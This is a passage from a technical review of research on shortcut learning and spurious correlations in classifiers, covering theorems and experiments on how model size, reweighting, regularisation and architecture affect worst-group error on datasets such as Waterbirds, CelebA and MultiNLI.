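The theorem's conditions are extreme. With 100 minority examples making up 1 in 2,001 of the total, the training set must contain at least 200,100 examples, and at that size the noise variance of the spurious feature must be below about 0.004. The theorem therefore proves that extra parameters can ruin worst-group performance, but it gives little indication of how often they do so under ordinary conditions.

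### The simulation

Sagawa and colleagues also ran a simulation with a larger minority, using 3,000 training points, 90% of them in the majority groups. Each point had 200 dimensions: 100 noisy copies of the label, with noise variance 100, and 100 noisy copies of the spurious attribute, with noise variance 1. Averaging the 100 copies of the label reduces their noise variance to 1, so this setup is roughly the one in the first row of the table above.

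The classifier in the simulation was a random-features model with no separate noise features. A random-features model is a network with one hidden layer whose first set of weights stays at its random starting values. Training adjusts only the weights from the hidden units to the output. The number of hidden units measures the model's capacity.

With reweighting, the lowest worst-group error was 28.5%, from a model too small to fit all the training points. The worst-group error of very large models levelled off at about 55%, although their average error was lower than the small models'. Very small models also did badly on the worst group, because a few random features cannot represent the core feature well.

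A control experiment links the harm to the spurious feature. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious copies with pure noise, a large model had the lowest worst-group error. Overfitting in general therefore can't explain the 55%.

They then varied the two quantities the counting argument depends on. With groups of equal size, large models had a lower worst-group error than all the small ones. When they changed the noise in the spurious feature but kept the core noise fixed, small models did better only if the core feature was at least as noisy. Worst-group error also rose with model size in their experiments on photographs of faces and birds.

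Two remedies also fit the memorisation account. The first is strong regularisation, which stops a large model from fitting every point. It lowered large models' worst-group error under reweighting, and with a strong enough penalty they outperformed small ones in the simulation. The second is discarding majority examples until all groups are the same size. In the counting example, this leaves 600 points, of which a spurious-only rule would have to memorise 300 and a core-only rule about 95. Extra parameters reduced the worst-group error on data balanced this way. The harm therefore depends on the training method as well as the number of parameters.

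### Other ways of fitting the data perfectly

The maximum-margin solution is only one of many perfect fits. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove in *Malign Overfitting* that in some settings no training method can reliably find a perfect fit that ignores the marker.

The analysis covers linear classifiers trained on data from two hospitals. The core feature has the same relationship to the label at both. The spurious feature has strength 1 at the first hospital and a different strength at the second. At a new hospital, it could have any strength from −1 to 1, where −1 means that its relationship to the label is reversed. Robust error is the highest error over that range. The training method is given the hospital that each example came from.

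For any sample sizes above 65 per hospital, and over a wide range of strengths at the second hospital, Wald and colleagues show that there are settings with these properties:

- Any classifier that fits all the training data with a specified margin has a robust error of at least 1/2, with probability at least 99%. The required margin can be arbitrarily small.
- A method that does not insist on a perfect fit achieves a robust error below any chosen target, also with probability at least 99%.

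A classifier that uses only the core feature would also fit the training data perfectly, but the inputs have so many dimensions that the examples do not contain enough information to distinguish it from the other perfect fits.

The successful method has two stages. The first uses half of the data to build a separate classifier for each hospital. The second uses the other half to choose two weights for combining the classifiers' scores, under the constraint that diseased patients have the same average score at both hospitals. If the spurious feature has strength 1 at the first hospital and −0.5 at the second, giving the second classifier twice the weight of the first cancels the feature out. The first stage can have many parameters because the second has only two, which is too few to memorise anything.

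In simulations with 800 examples from one hospital and 100 from the other, several existing methods for removing spurious features worked well when the inputs had few dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew and these methods began to fit the training data perfectly, their robust accuracy fell to about that of ordinary training, while the two-stage method remained accurate.

This result is more general than Sagawa and colleagues' theorem because it covers every method that fits the data with a margin, but it depends on the setting. For example, when the hospitals are similar in size and the margins are small, the proof works only if the core signal is sufficiently weaker than the spurious one.

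### Ordinary training when the core feature is noisy

Most classifiers are trained without reweighting. Without it, worst-group error in the simulation by Sagawa and colleagues was above 48% at every model size, so small models did not avoid the problem.

A calculation with unlimited data shows why. Suppose the minority share is 10%, the core noise variance is 1 and the marker has no noise. The best possible estimate of the log odds of disease is

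2*x* + 2.2*a*

where 2.2 is ln 9, since marker and label agree nine times as often as they disagree. A diseased patient without a marker has *a* = −1, so the classifier makes a mistake whenever *x* is below 1.1. This happens 54% of the time. The average error over all patients is only 7%, compared with 16% for a classifier that uses the core feature alone.

Ordinary training thus favours the marker even in a model with two parameters, because the marker contains information about the label that the noisy core feature lacks. Reweighting makes the marker and label independent, which removes the second term and lowers the error to 16% in every group. In this setting, extra parameters do harm by cancelling the benefit of reweighting.

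### Ordinary training when the core feature is enough

Bombari and Mondelli instead assume a linear model in which the label *g* is a weighted sum of the core inputs plus label noise. The spurious inputs are correlated with the core inputs but add nothing to the prediction once the core inputs are known.

Without regularisation, the reliance *C* averages zero when there are more examples than inputs. This is because the least-squares solution equals the true weights, which are zero for the spurious inputs, plus an error that comes only from the label noise and averages zero. When there are many inputs and far more examples than inputs, *C* is also close to zero in any single training run.

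Ridge regression adds a penalty on the sum of squared weights, and this changes the result. Suppose there is one core input *x* and one spurious input *s*, both with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.9, and the label is exactly *x*. With unlimited data and a penalty τ, the weights are:

| Penalty τ | Weight on *x* | Weight on *s* | Reliance *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
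| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Splitting a weight between two similar inputs reduces the sum of squares, so a penalty shifts some of the weight to the spurious input. At the largest penalty, the two weights are almost equal, and *C* is low only because both are small. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the same type of formula describes *C* when there are many inputs and many examples. With limited data, the τ in the formula is larger than the penalty applied.

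Their second theorem connects this to overparameterised models. It concerns a random-features model with *p* hidden units, trained with squared loss and a ridge penalty λ, which may be zero. With *n* examples and 2*d* inputs, its predictions approach those of a linear ridge regression with the penalty

λ̃ = (μ̃² / μ₁²) · (2*d* / *n*) + (2*d* / (μ₁² *p*)) · λ

Here μ₁² measures the linear part of the function that each hidden unit applies, and μ̃² measures the nonlinear part. The theorem assumes that:

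- *p* grows faster than *n* (log *n*)⁴, but no faster than some power of *n*
- *n* grows in proportion to *d*
- the function in the hidden units is nonlinear, has a nonzero linear part, has a bounded slope and is odd, meaning that changing the sign of its input changes the sign of its output
- the inputs have mean zero and no heavy tails

The first term is positive even with λ = 0, so a very wide nonlinear model behaves as if it had a ridge penalty. It relies on the spurious inputs when the corresponding linear ridge regression would. Bombari and Mondelli tested this with *d* = 400, *n* = 2,000 and *p* = 20,000. For the tanh function, μ̃²/μ₁² is about 0.1, so the formula gives a penalty of about 0.04. The tanh model had a clearly positive *C* without any explicit penalty. For a nearly linear function with a ratio of 0.01, *C* was close to zero. A network with one hidden layer of 300 units,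 trained with almost no regularisation, also relied on spurious features in two image datasets.

The theorem compares a linear model with plenty of data to a very wide nonlinear one, and the nonlinearity matters as much as the width. It does not show that reliance keeps growing with width, because the first term of the formula does not contain *p* and the second shrinks as *p* grows. The implicit penalty also shrinks with more examples per input.

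Regularisation seems to have opposite effects in the two papers because their training setups differ. For Sagawa and colleagues, it prevents a perfect fit, which allows reweighting to work again. Bombari and Mondelli do not reweight, and their unregularised linear model already finds the right weights, so a penalty can only move the model away from those weights.

### Settings in which extra parameters help

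Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, also study random-features models but reach a much more favourable conclusion. In covariate shift, the input distribution changes but the rule connecting inputs to labels stays the same. Here the labels come from a linear rule plus noise. A shift is "hard" if the variance of the new data, relative to that of the training data, is larger in directions where the training data varied little.

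Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that adding hidden units never increases the error on the shifted data when three conditions hold: the inputs have the same overall scale before and after the shift, the model has more hidden units than training examples, and there is no explicit penalty. Under the same conditions, if the shift is hard, adding hidden units also never increases the difference between shifted and unshifted error.

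Tripuraneni and colleagues also find that an infinitely wide model is equivalent to ridge regression, much as Bombari and Mondelli do. They reach a different conclusion because they assume the labels follow a rule whose weights are drawn at random, with no direction favoured over another, so no part of the input is spurious. Spreading weight over correlated inputs does no particular harm if all of them matter equally on average.

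The measured benefit of extra width also depends on the width at which the comparison starts. In these models, error peaks sharply where the number of hidden units equals the number of training examples, because the model can only just fit the label noise and needs very large weights to do so. Part of the benefit of extra width comes from moving the model away from this peak.

As with the image classifiers in the previous section, the smaller gap does not imply greater effective robustness. In the same setting, the errors on shifted and unshifted data lie on a straight line as the width varies, and a wider model only moves along that line. The slope is at least 1 for hard shifts. When Tripuraneni and colleagues chose the ridge penalty that minimised error on unshifted data, the error under hard shifts no longer fell steadily with width.

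Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, allow a nonlinear rule for the labels. They add a random shift to each input and assume the shift is independent of the original input. They also assume "benign overfitting", where a model fits the noise in its training labels with almost no loss of accuracy on data from the same source.

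In this setting, the error on unshifted data approaches its minimum as the training set grows, but the error on shifted data does not. Hao and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the excess error under the shift, and both contain the term

σ² · τ · *p*/*m*

where σ² is the variance of the label noise, τ is the strength of the shift, *p* is the number of inputs and *m* is the number of hidden units. Doubling *m* halves this term. Other terms do not depend on *m*, so a wider model still has some excess error. Averaging several independently trained models has a similar effect, but the gain disappears as *m* becomes much larger than *p*.

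The factor σ² indicates that the extra parameters act on label noise here. A shift amplifies the effect of the noise that the model has memorised, and a wider model spreads that noise more thinly. Shortcuts play no part because the inputs vary independently, so no input can stand in for another as a marker does for disease.

### Minority groups that follow a different rule

Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) study a setting closer to shortcut learning in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* The majority and minority groups have the same input distribution, but the label is a different weighted sum of the inputs in each group. They train a random-features model on the pooled data without reweighting and measure its squared error on the minority group. Once the model has more hidden units than training examples, adding more units either reduces this error or leaves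 it unchanged.

Two assumptions explain most of the difference from Sagawa and colleagues' result. The first is that training does not use reweighting, so small models give the minority no special protection that extra parameters could remove. The second is that both groups have the same distribution of inputs, so there is no separate marker whose agreement with the core feature distinguishes the majority from the minority. In Sagawa and colleagues' data, the groups have different inputs, and large reweighted models still fail on the minority. Maity and colleagues are therefore too optimistic about shortcuts when they call identical inputs the worst case for the minority, on the grounds that a large model could otherwise tell the groups apart and treat them separately.

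The result also has exceptions. In a plain linear model with little label noise, increasing overparameterisation worsened predictions for the minority. When Maity and colleagues switched from regression to classification, the effect depended on the angle between the two groups' weight vectors. Extra parameters helped the minority if the angle was acute and hurt it if the angle was obtuse.

To see how this relates to shortcuts, suppose there are two inputs, the first with the same effect in both groups and the second with opposite effects. If the weights are (2, 1) for the majority and (2, −1) for the minority, the shared input dominates and the two weight vectors are 53° apart. Changing the weights to (1, 2) and (1, −2) makes the input whose effect reverses dominate, and the angle grows to 127°. Extra parameters therefore hurt when the input whose effect reverses is the stronger one, which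 resembles the condition in Sagawa and colleagues' simulation.

Even where extra parameters help, error on the minority group usually remains high. Maity and colleagues recommend against relying on model size to protect the minority group, and find that discarding majority examples works much better when the two groups follow very different rules. If the rules are similar, discarding data can make a large model slightly worse.

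*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) suggests that the minority group's test error need not rise or fall steadily as model size increases. In its theoretical model, the error can peak at different sizes, depending on the ratio of input features to training examples and the fraction of those features that are core. When there are about as many input features as examples, the error of overparameterised models generally levels off at a higher value. Extraneous features with higher variance can also increase it. A study that tested only two or three sizes could therefore find either a rising or a falling trend, depending on where those sizes fell relative to a peak.

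### Training that stops early

Most of these results describe the solution that training eventually reaches, but training may stop before a model has learned what distinguishes the minority. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) analyse data whose groups differ in size and variance. They show that a model trained on all groups can stay close to a "stereotypical" model that has learned only the majority's traits, and they derive a lower bound on the additional training needed to move away from that model.

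LaBonte and Muthukumar, whose network learned a linear shortcut before the XOR rule, describe how a spurious feature can suppress the core feature. The weights on the spurious feature grow exponentially at first, and the network soon classifies the majority examples with large margins, so they produce little further learning. The minority examples are too few to compensate, and the core feature stays suppressed.

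Memorisation can't be the cause, because the network sees new examples at every step. The result holds for any width within a broad range that grows with the number of inputs. In preliminary experiments with a larger minority, the network does eventually learn XOR, but it also retains the spurious feature, and separate groups of hidden units end up representing each.

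## Linear models and networks with hidden layers on constructed data

Most of the theorems above compare a wide model with a narrower one of the same kind. Adding a hidden layer to a linear model not only makes it larger but also lets it compute nonlinear functions. Several groups have studied this change on datasets where they control both the core and spurious features. On some of these datasets, adding a hidden layer makes the model rely on the shortcut, while on others the model needs a hidden layer to learn the core feature.

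### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often it gives the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. On an X-ray, a large bright marker is more available than a faint shadow, even if the shadow predicts disease better.

In the main experiments by Hermann and colleagues, each example starts as two numbers, one for the core feature and one for the spurious feature. Each number has a mean of +μ in one class and −μ in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, so a larger μ makes the feature more predictive. The sign of the core number gives the right label 90% of the time. They then multiply each number by its own amplification factor and place both in a 100-dimensional input, each along its own random direction. Amplifying the spurious feature makes it more available without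 making it more predictive.

They tested each trained model on a grid of 900 combinations of the two numbers, including many in which the features disagree. The reliance score is how closely the model's answers follow the spurious feature, minus how closely they follow the core feature. Even the best possible classifier uses the spurious feature to some extent here, because the two numbers are correlated within each class. The "shortcut bias" is therefore the model's score minus the best classifier's score.

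With equally predictive features, a network with eight layers of 128 units relied too much on the amplified one. With enough amplification, it relied more on the spurious feature even when that feature was less predictive than the core. One such network had a bias of 0.53, on a scale from −1 to +1. Hermann and colleagues also compared architectures:

| Models compared | Amplification of spurious relative to core | Predictivity of spurious feature | Result |
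|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ReLU and tanh units, depth 2 | 32 | 90% | More bias with ReLU or tanh |
| Linear and ReLU units, one hidden layer | Varied | Varied | Linear relatively unbiased, ReLU biased |
| ReLU networks of different depths | 64 | 85% | Bias rises with depth |

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The networks in the first row all have the same number of parameters. A stack of linear layers still computes a weighted sum, so the extra parameters don't let it compute any new functions. The difference in bias must therefore come from the nonlinearity, not from the parameter count.

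However, the design suits linear models, because the best possible classifier is linear. Hermann and colleagues also trained with squared loss, and the predictions of a least-squares linear model do not depend on a feature's scale, because if a feature becomes 64 times larger, its best weight becomes 64 times smaller. A ReLU network could represent the same rule, so its bias comes from training rather than from a limit on what it can represent.

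They also give a theoretical account, for very wide networks with one hidden layer. It measures how much the learned function changes shape when one feature is amplified slightly more. In an approximation of a ReLU network, the function is more sensitive to the spurious feature whenever

(amplification × μ) for the spurious feature > (amplification × μ) for the core feature

Predictivities of 90%, 85% and 60% correspond to μ = 1.28, 1.04 and 0.25. A spurious feature therefore needs only 1.24 times the core feature's amplification if it is right 85% of the time, but about five times if it is right 60% of the time.

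Hermann and colleagues prove that a linear network's sensitivity is the same for both features, but this proof supports linear models less strongly than the experiments do. It assumes that examples of the same class are almost identical. In that limit, a linear network can learn only one function, up to a constant factor, so its sensitivity to both features is zero. However, that function still gives a feature four times the weight of the other if its amplification is twice as large.

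Availability also matters in images. When Hermann and colleagues coded the two features as the colours of a circle and a square, an 18-layer image network relied too much on the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour was less predictive. On Waterbirds, enlarging the bird or removing colour from the background improved accuracy on images where bird and background conflict.

### Simplicity bias

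Gradient training changes the parameters in small steps that reduce the loss, so it tends to learn easy features first, a tendency called simplicity bias. Once the easy features classify most examples confidently, little loss remains to drive the learning of harder ones.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, define a feature's simplicity as the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as that feature allows. A linear feature needs one piece. A "seven-slab" feature needs six, because the two classes alternate over seven intervals.

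One of their experiments combines a linear feature that predicts the label correctly 95% of the time with many seven-slab features that each predict it correctly 100% of the time. They trained fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers of 100, 200 or 300 units, and tuned the training settings for each. All six networks reached a test accuracy of 94% to 95%. When the researchers shuffled the linear feature between examples, accuracy fell to 50%, so the slab features contributed nothing. Yet the same networks reached 100% when trained on data without the linear feature. On the data with the linear feature, training accuracy was above 98%, which suggests that the networks memorised many of the examples that the linear feature misclassified.

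A linear classifier would also have depended on the linear feature, since no single straight boundary can separate the slabs. The networks could have used their hidden layers to separate the slabs, but training did not find this better solution.

Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in larger networks. They stacked images of the digits 0 and 1 on top of photographs of cars and trucks, so that either half was enough to predict the label. Four standard deep image networks used only the digits, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer, including overparameterised ones. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) defined simplicity bias more generally and showed that the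 same type of network has it.

If simplicity bias is the cause, a spurious feature should do little harm when it is harder to learn than the core feature. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, tested this with an 18-layer network and similar stacked images. The core feature was a picture of a coat or a dress, and the spurious feature matched the label perfectly in training. They then blanked out the spurious half:

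| Spurious half | Easier to learn than the clothes? | Accuracy on clothes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 or 1 | Yes | 50.8% |
| Aeroplane or car | No | 99.0% |

How easy a feature is to learn depends on the model, as in the example of the stars and moons. Murali and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the position of a white patch reveals the label. A network that processes each part of the image separately and then pools the results without regard to position cannot learn this shortcut, so a change of architecture can remove a shortcut without making the network smaller. Some networks for infrared pathology images also ignore spatial structure.

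### The XOR model, step by step

LaBonte and Muthukumar give the most detailed account of a network learning a simple spurious feature before a complex core one. Each input is a list of *d* values, all +1 or −1. The label equals the core feature, −*x*₁*x*₂, which is +1 when exactly one of the first two values is +1. The spurious feature is *x*₃, which agrees with the label except in a minority share λ of the examples. The remaining values are noise.

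A linear model cannot represent the XOR rule, as the earlier example with two signs on an X-ray showed. It cannot make partial use of the rule either, because the average product of the label with either *x*₁ or *x*₂ is zero. With *x*₃, the average product is 1 − 2λ, or 0.8 if the minority share λ is 10%. Given enough data, a linear model therefore puts all its weight on *x*₃. With that minority share, it is right on 90% of examples like the training data and on none of the minority, however long it trains.

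A network with a hidden layer can do better. Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that such a network learns XOR when there is no spurious feature. The number of examples it needs grows only slightly faster than *d*. LaBonte and Muthukumar add the spurious feature and follow the weights of each hidden unit through three phases:

1. In a very short first phase, each unit's weight on *x*₃ takes the same sign as its output weight. From then on, every unit pushes the network's answer towards *x*₃.
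2. The weights on *x*₃ grow exponentially. The weights on the XOR feature can grow at a similar rate, but the initial push behind them is smaller by a factor of about √*d*, ignoring logarithms. By the end of this phase, the network's answers follow *x*₃ almost entirely.
3. This phase takes up most of the training time. The weights on *x*₃ keep growing, but slowly, and they keep the XOR feature suppressed.

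The order of learning in the first two phases holds for any fixed minority share below one half. The proof of the third phase requires the minority share to shrink faster than 1/log *d*. With a fixed share, the weights on *x*₃ eventually overshoot. The errors on the minority then outweigh the remaining gains on the majority, so the weights on *x*₃ shrink and the XOR feature can start to grow.

LaBonte and Muthukumar derive a formula for when the XOR feature overtakes *x*₃ in a simplified model of a single hidden unit. With a starting XOR weight of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.05, the formula gives about 250 steps for a minority share of 10% and about 1,200 for a share of 1%. In their simulations of a full network with 10 hidden units, several units learned XOR around step 500 when the minority was large enough. A network stopped early could therefore look as dependent on the shortcut as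 a linear model, even if longer training would have made it less dependent.

### Why linear models take shortcuts in easy tasks

Linear classifiers can use a spurious feature even when a linear function of the core inputs separates the classes perfectly. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) show this in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, using tasks in which the spurious feature takes only two values. They give two reasons why it happens.

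**Geometric skew** arises when the majority contains harder examples than the minority. Suppose the core signs have strength *x*, positive for disease and negative for health, and the marker is *s* = +2 or −2. In the training data, the majority have faint signs (*x* = ±1) and the minority have clear ones (*x* = ±4). A classifier that uses only *x* gets everything right. But the maximum-margin classifier is 0.4*x* + 0.3*s*:

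| Patient | *x* | *s* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, with marker (training) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Sick, no marker (training) | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| Sick, faint signs, no marker (new) | 1 | −2 | −0.2 |

The new patient gets the wrong label. The marker helps with the faint cases, and the clear cases can lose some of their margin and still be classified correctly.

This skew can arise even when both groups have the same distribution of core features, because a larger sample probably contains more hard cases. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights needed to separate images of handwritten digits grow with the number of images, so using the core feature to fit only a small minority takes smaller weights than using it to fit the whole dataset. When they added a spurious feature to the digits and reversed its correlation with the label at test time, the accuracy of a maximum-margin classifier fell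 steadily as the training correlation increased.

**Statistical skew** comes from slow convergence on imbalanced data. Suppose *x* and *s* are both ±1, *x* always matches the label and *s* matches it in 95% of examples. The maximum-margin classifier gives *s* no weight, but gradient descent approaches that classifier extremely slowly. Under exponential loss, which behaves much like logistic loss here, the weight on *s* soon settles near ½ ln(0.95/0.05) = 1.47, where the gradients from the majority and minority examples cancel. The weight on *x* keeps growing, but only logarithmically with training time. If time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, the weight on *s* is still 24% of the weight on *x* at time 1,000, and 11% at time 1,000,000.

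In this small example, the leftover weight causes no errors as long as the marker keeps its strength. At time 1,000, a reversed marker would have to be more than four times as strong as in training to change the answer. In harder tasks, with examples closer to the boundary, a smaller change would be enough.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one in which the spurious feature agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. Duplication does not change the geometry of the data, so this set differed from the balanced one only in its statistical skew. Networks trained on the unbalanced set were less robust to changes in the spurious feature, for both digits and small photographs.

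Amplification can also lead a linear model to a shortcut. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs: a perfect core feature of ±1, a spurious feature of ±10 that was right 90% of the time, and 298 noise features. The classifier reached 100% accuracy in training, but less than 40% on test data in which the spurious feature was right only 10% of the time. To reach a margin of 1, it needs a weight of 1 on the core feature but only 0.1 on the spurious one, and it can use the noise features to memorise the minority of examples where the spurious feature is wrong. The model is not overparameterised, but it has about three times as many parameters as there are minority examples, the only ones it needs to memorise.

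Puli and colleagues trace the problem to logistic loss, which keeps falling as margins grow. They propose losses that rise once a margin passes a target. They prove that if every training example has the same margin and there are fewer inputs than examples, their linear classifier uses only the core feature. Squared loss also penalises margins that are too large, which probably helps explain why Hermann and colleagues' linear models coped with strong amplification.

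Controlling the margins does not always work, though. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse linear networks trained with squared loss on clustered data. If the cluster centres have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the size of the weight in the direction of a cluster is

π / (σ² + π)

where π is the cluster's share of the data and σ² is the variance within clusters. With no variance, a majority cluster with 45% of the data and a minority cluster with 5% both get a weight of 1. With a variance of 0.1, the weights are 0.82 and 0.33. The features of the majority thus have more influence on the output even after training has converged. The proof by Hermann and colleagues assumes very little variance, which would hide this effect.

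### Adding a hidden layer and widening one

Whether a linear model is safer than a network depends on the core feature and on the training loss:

| Constructed data | Linear model | Network with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear features, spurious one amplified, squared loss | Close to the best possible rule | Relies too much on the spurious feature |
| XOR core feature, linear spurious feature | Can use only the spurious feature | Learns the spurious feature first and may learn the core later |
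| Perfect linear core feature, amplified spurious feature, logistic loss | Relies on the spurious feature | Also relies on it |

A linear model on raw X-ray pixels is probably closest to the second row, because signs of disease vary in position and shape, so no fixed weighted sum of pixels captures them well. A linear model on a few measurements chosen by a radiologist could be closer to the first row.

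None of these comparisons shows what happens when a network with a hidden layer becomes wider. Adding the first nonlinear layer lets a model represent rules such as XOR, for which four hidden units are enough. Going from 100 units to 1,000 may make the rule easier to find, but a network with 100 units can already represent it. Shah and colleagues saw almost no difference between widths of 100 and 300, and LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem covers a wide range of widths. Hermann and colleagues varied both width and depth, but the trend they report is for depth.

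Extra width gives a network more room to memorise, which matters most when training relies on reweighting. A hospital whose logistic regression is more reliable than its deep network has little reason to expect that narrowing the deep network would make it more reliable.

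## Experiments that vary model size when the spurious feature is known

In constructed data, a formula generates both the core and the spurious feature. Real photographs and sentences have no such formula, but in a few public datasets every example is labeled for a spurious feature, so researchers can compute worst-group error for networks of any size. Two studies of such datasets seem to contradict each other. One found that larger networks did much worse on the smallest groups, and the other found that they did no worse and sometimes better.

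### Three tasks with labelled groups

| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| MultiNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neither | Negation word | 205,357 | 1,483 entailments with a negation |

CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. About 44% of the training images show women who are not blond, 14% blond women, 41% men who are not blond and 1% blond men. Gender is correlated with blond hair, but only about 24% of the women are blond, so a rule that used gender alone would label nobody blond. Since only 2% of the men are blond, a classifier that uses gender together with the hair requires stronger evidence to label a man blond than to label a woman blond.

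Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, has 3,498 training images of landbirds on land, 184 of landbirds on water, 1,057 of waterbirds on water, and 56 of waterbirds on land. The background alone therefore predicts the type of bird correctly in 95% of the training images. The test set splits each type evenly between the two backgrounds, which makes the error rates for the rare groups less noisy.

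Each MultiNLI example is a pair of sentences, and the task is to say whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions contain words such as "no" and "never" far more often than entailments do. The pair "The shop stayed open all night" and "The shop never closed" belongs to the smallest group, entailments that contain a negation word.

### Larger networks under reweighting

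Sagawa and colleagues varied model size differently on the two image datasets. For CelebA, they trained a ten-layer convolutional network and increased its width from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed every image through a frozen, pretrained 18-layer network and trained a random-features model with 1 to 10,000 features on its output. Both experiments used reweighting, which in CelebA makes a blond man count about 50 times as much as a woman who is not blond.

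| Worst-group error | Best small model, reweighted | Models with no training errors, reweighted | ERM, across sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% (width 1) | Over 60% | Over 50% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% (90 random features) | 42.4% at best | About 44% |

The best small models misclassified 12.4% of the worst group's training examples in CelebA and 17.7% in Waterbirds, while the large models made no training errors. The large models also had lower average test error, but they did worst on blond men and on waterbirds on land, the groups that reweighting is meant to protect.

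The last two columns of the table are close, as expected from the theorem about reweighting. Small models did better only when reweighting gave the minority more weight, and their average error was then higher. The width-1 CelebA network had an average error of 11.3%, compared with 4.6% for the widest network under ERM.

Sagawa and colleagues also trained the image models with a much stronger penalty on large weights. This greatly reduced the worst-group error of large reweighted models on both Waterbirds and CelebA. Larger models then seemed to do better than small ones on Waterbirds, but a small network still had the lowest worst-group error on CelebA. The penalty made little difference to small models, and ERM's worst-group error remained high at every size.

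### Larger networks under ordinary training

Reweighting requires group labels, which most people who train classifiers don't have. Pham, Chan and colleagues therefore studied ERM alone, on a wider range of networks, in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021). They used all three tasks and a second CelebA task, in which the label is lipstick and the spurious feature is earrings.

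The image experiments varied depth in two families of convolutional networks, ResNet (18 to 152 layers) and VGG. They also varied width in an 18-layer ResNet and in MobileNet, a family designed for phones. The sentence experiments varied both the width and depth of BERT, an early transformer language model. Some networks started from pretrained weights and others from random ones. All were trained until they fitted the training data almost perfectly.

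| Starting weights | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | Both CelebA tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Worst-group error falls with size | Worst-group error falls with size | No clear effect |
| Random | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The clearest gain was on Waterbirds, where a pretrained ResNet with 152 layers had about 18% less worst-group error than one with 18 layers. Worst-group error did not rise appreciably with size in any series. Pham and colleagues repeated the experiments on reshuffled data to check that the trends were stable, and averaged the error over the last ten passes through the training data.

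One weakness is that every network in a series used the same learning rate and penalty. If those settings suited the larger networks better than the small ones, or the reverse, the trend with size would partly reflect the tuning. "No worse" is also an easy standard to meet here, because Pham and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of only 39.5% for ERM on Waterbirds and 58.4% on CelebA, which left little accuracy for extra size to reduce.

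### Why the two results are compatible

The training objective explains most of the difference. Under reweighting, a small network can do well on the minority, but a network large enough to memorise the training examples does worse. Under ERM, even small networks do poorly on the minority. Sagawa and colleagues found this themselves, and when Pham and colleagues repeated those experiments with ERM, the worst-group error fell slightly with size before levelling off, at around 50% on Waterbirds.

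The two papers also enlarged different parts of the model. The Waterbirds experiment with random features kept the same image-processing network and recombined its output into more features, which gave the classifier more room to memorise but no new information about birds. Replacing an 18-layer pretrained network with a 152-layer one changes the information the classifier receives, because the deeper network has learned different and usually better features from ImageNet.

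Pretraining therefore makes it hard to credit the Waterbirds gain to size, since equally large networks that started from random weights did not improve. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, provide evidence that feature quality matters more. They compared image networks by retraining the last layer of each on data with balanced groups, which shows how much information about the core feature the network contains. Worst-group accuracy after retraining rose linearly with ordinary test accuracy and depended very strongly on the pretraining method.

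These differences leave open what happens when researchers enlarge a pretrained network and also correct for imbalance. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, studied this combination with newer image networks as well as ResNet and BERT. They balanced the classes, which needs only the labels, rather than the groups. Larger pretrained models generally had better worst-group accuracy, but only with a suitable method of balancing. (They describe the earlier harmful effect of width as a result for ERM, but it came from reweighted training.)

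The suitable method depends on which class contains the small group. One option is to discard examples from the larger class until the classes are equal in size. In CelebA, this keeps all 1,387 blond men, because they are in the smaller class, and raises their share of the data from about 0.9% to 2.9%. In Waterbirds, landbirds are the larger class, so discarding cuts the 184 landbirds on water to about 56 and lowers worst-group accuracy.

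Another option is to keep all the data and show the network examples from the smaller class more often, or give them more weight. On CelebA this worked at first, but as training continued, worst-group accuracy collapsed until it was no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting on the few blond men, whom the network sees repeatedly. They deliberately trained for about three times as many steps as is usual on CelebA, and stopping at a well-chosen earlier point seems to prevent much of the drop. A network of a given size can therefore look robust or fragile depending on when training stops.

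### Changing the data or the last layer

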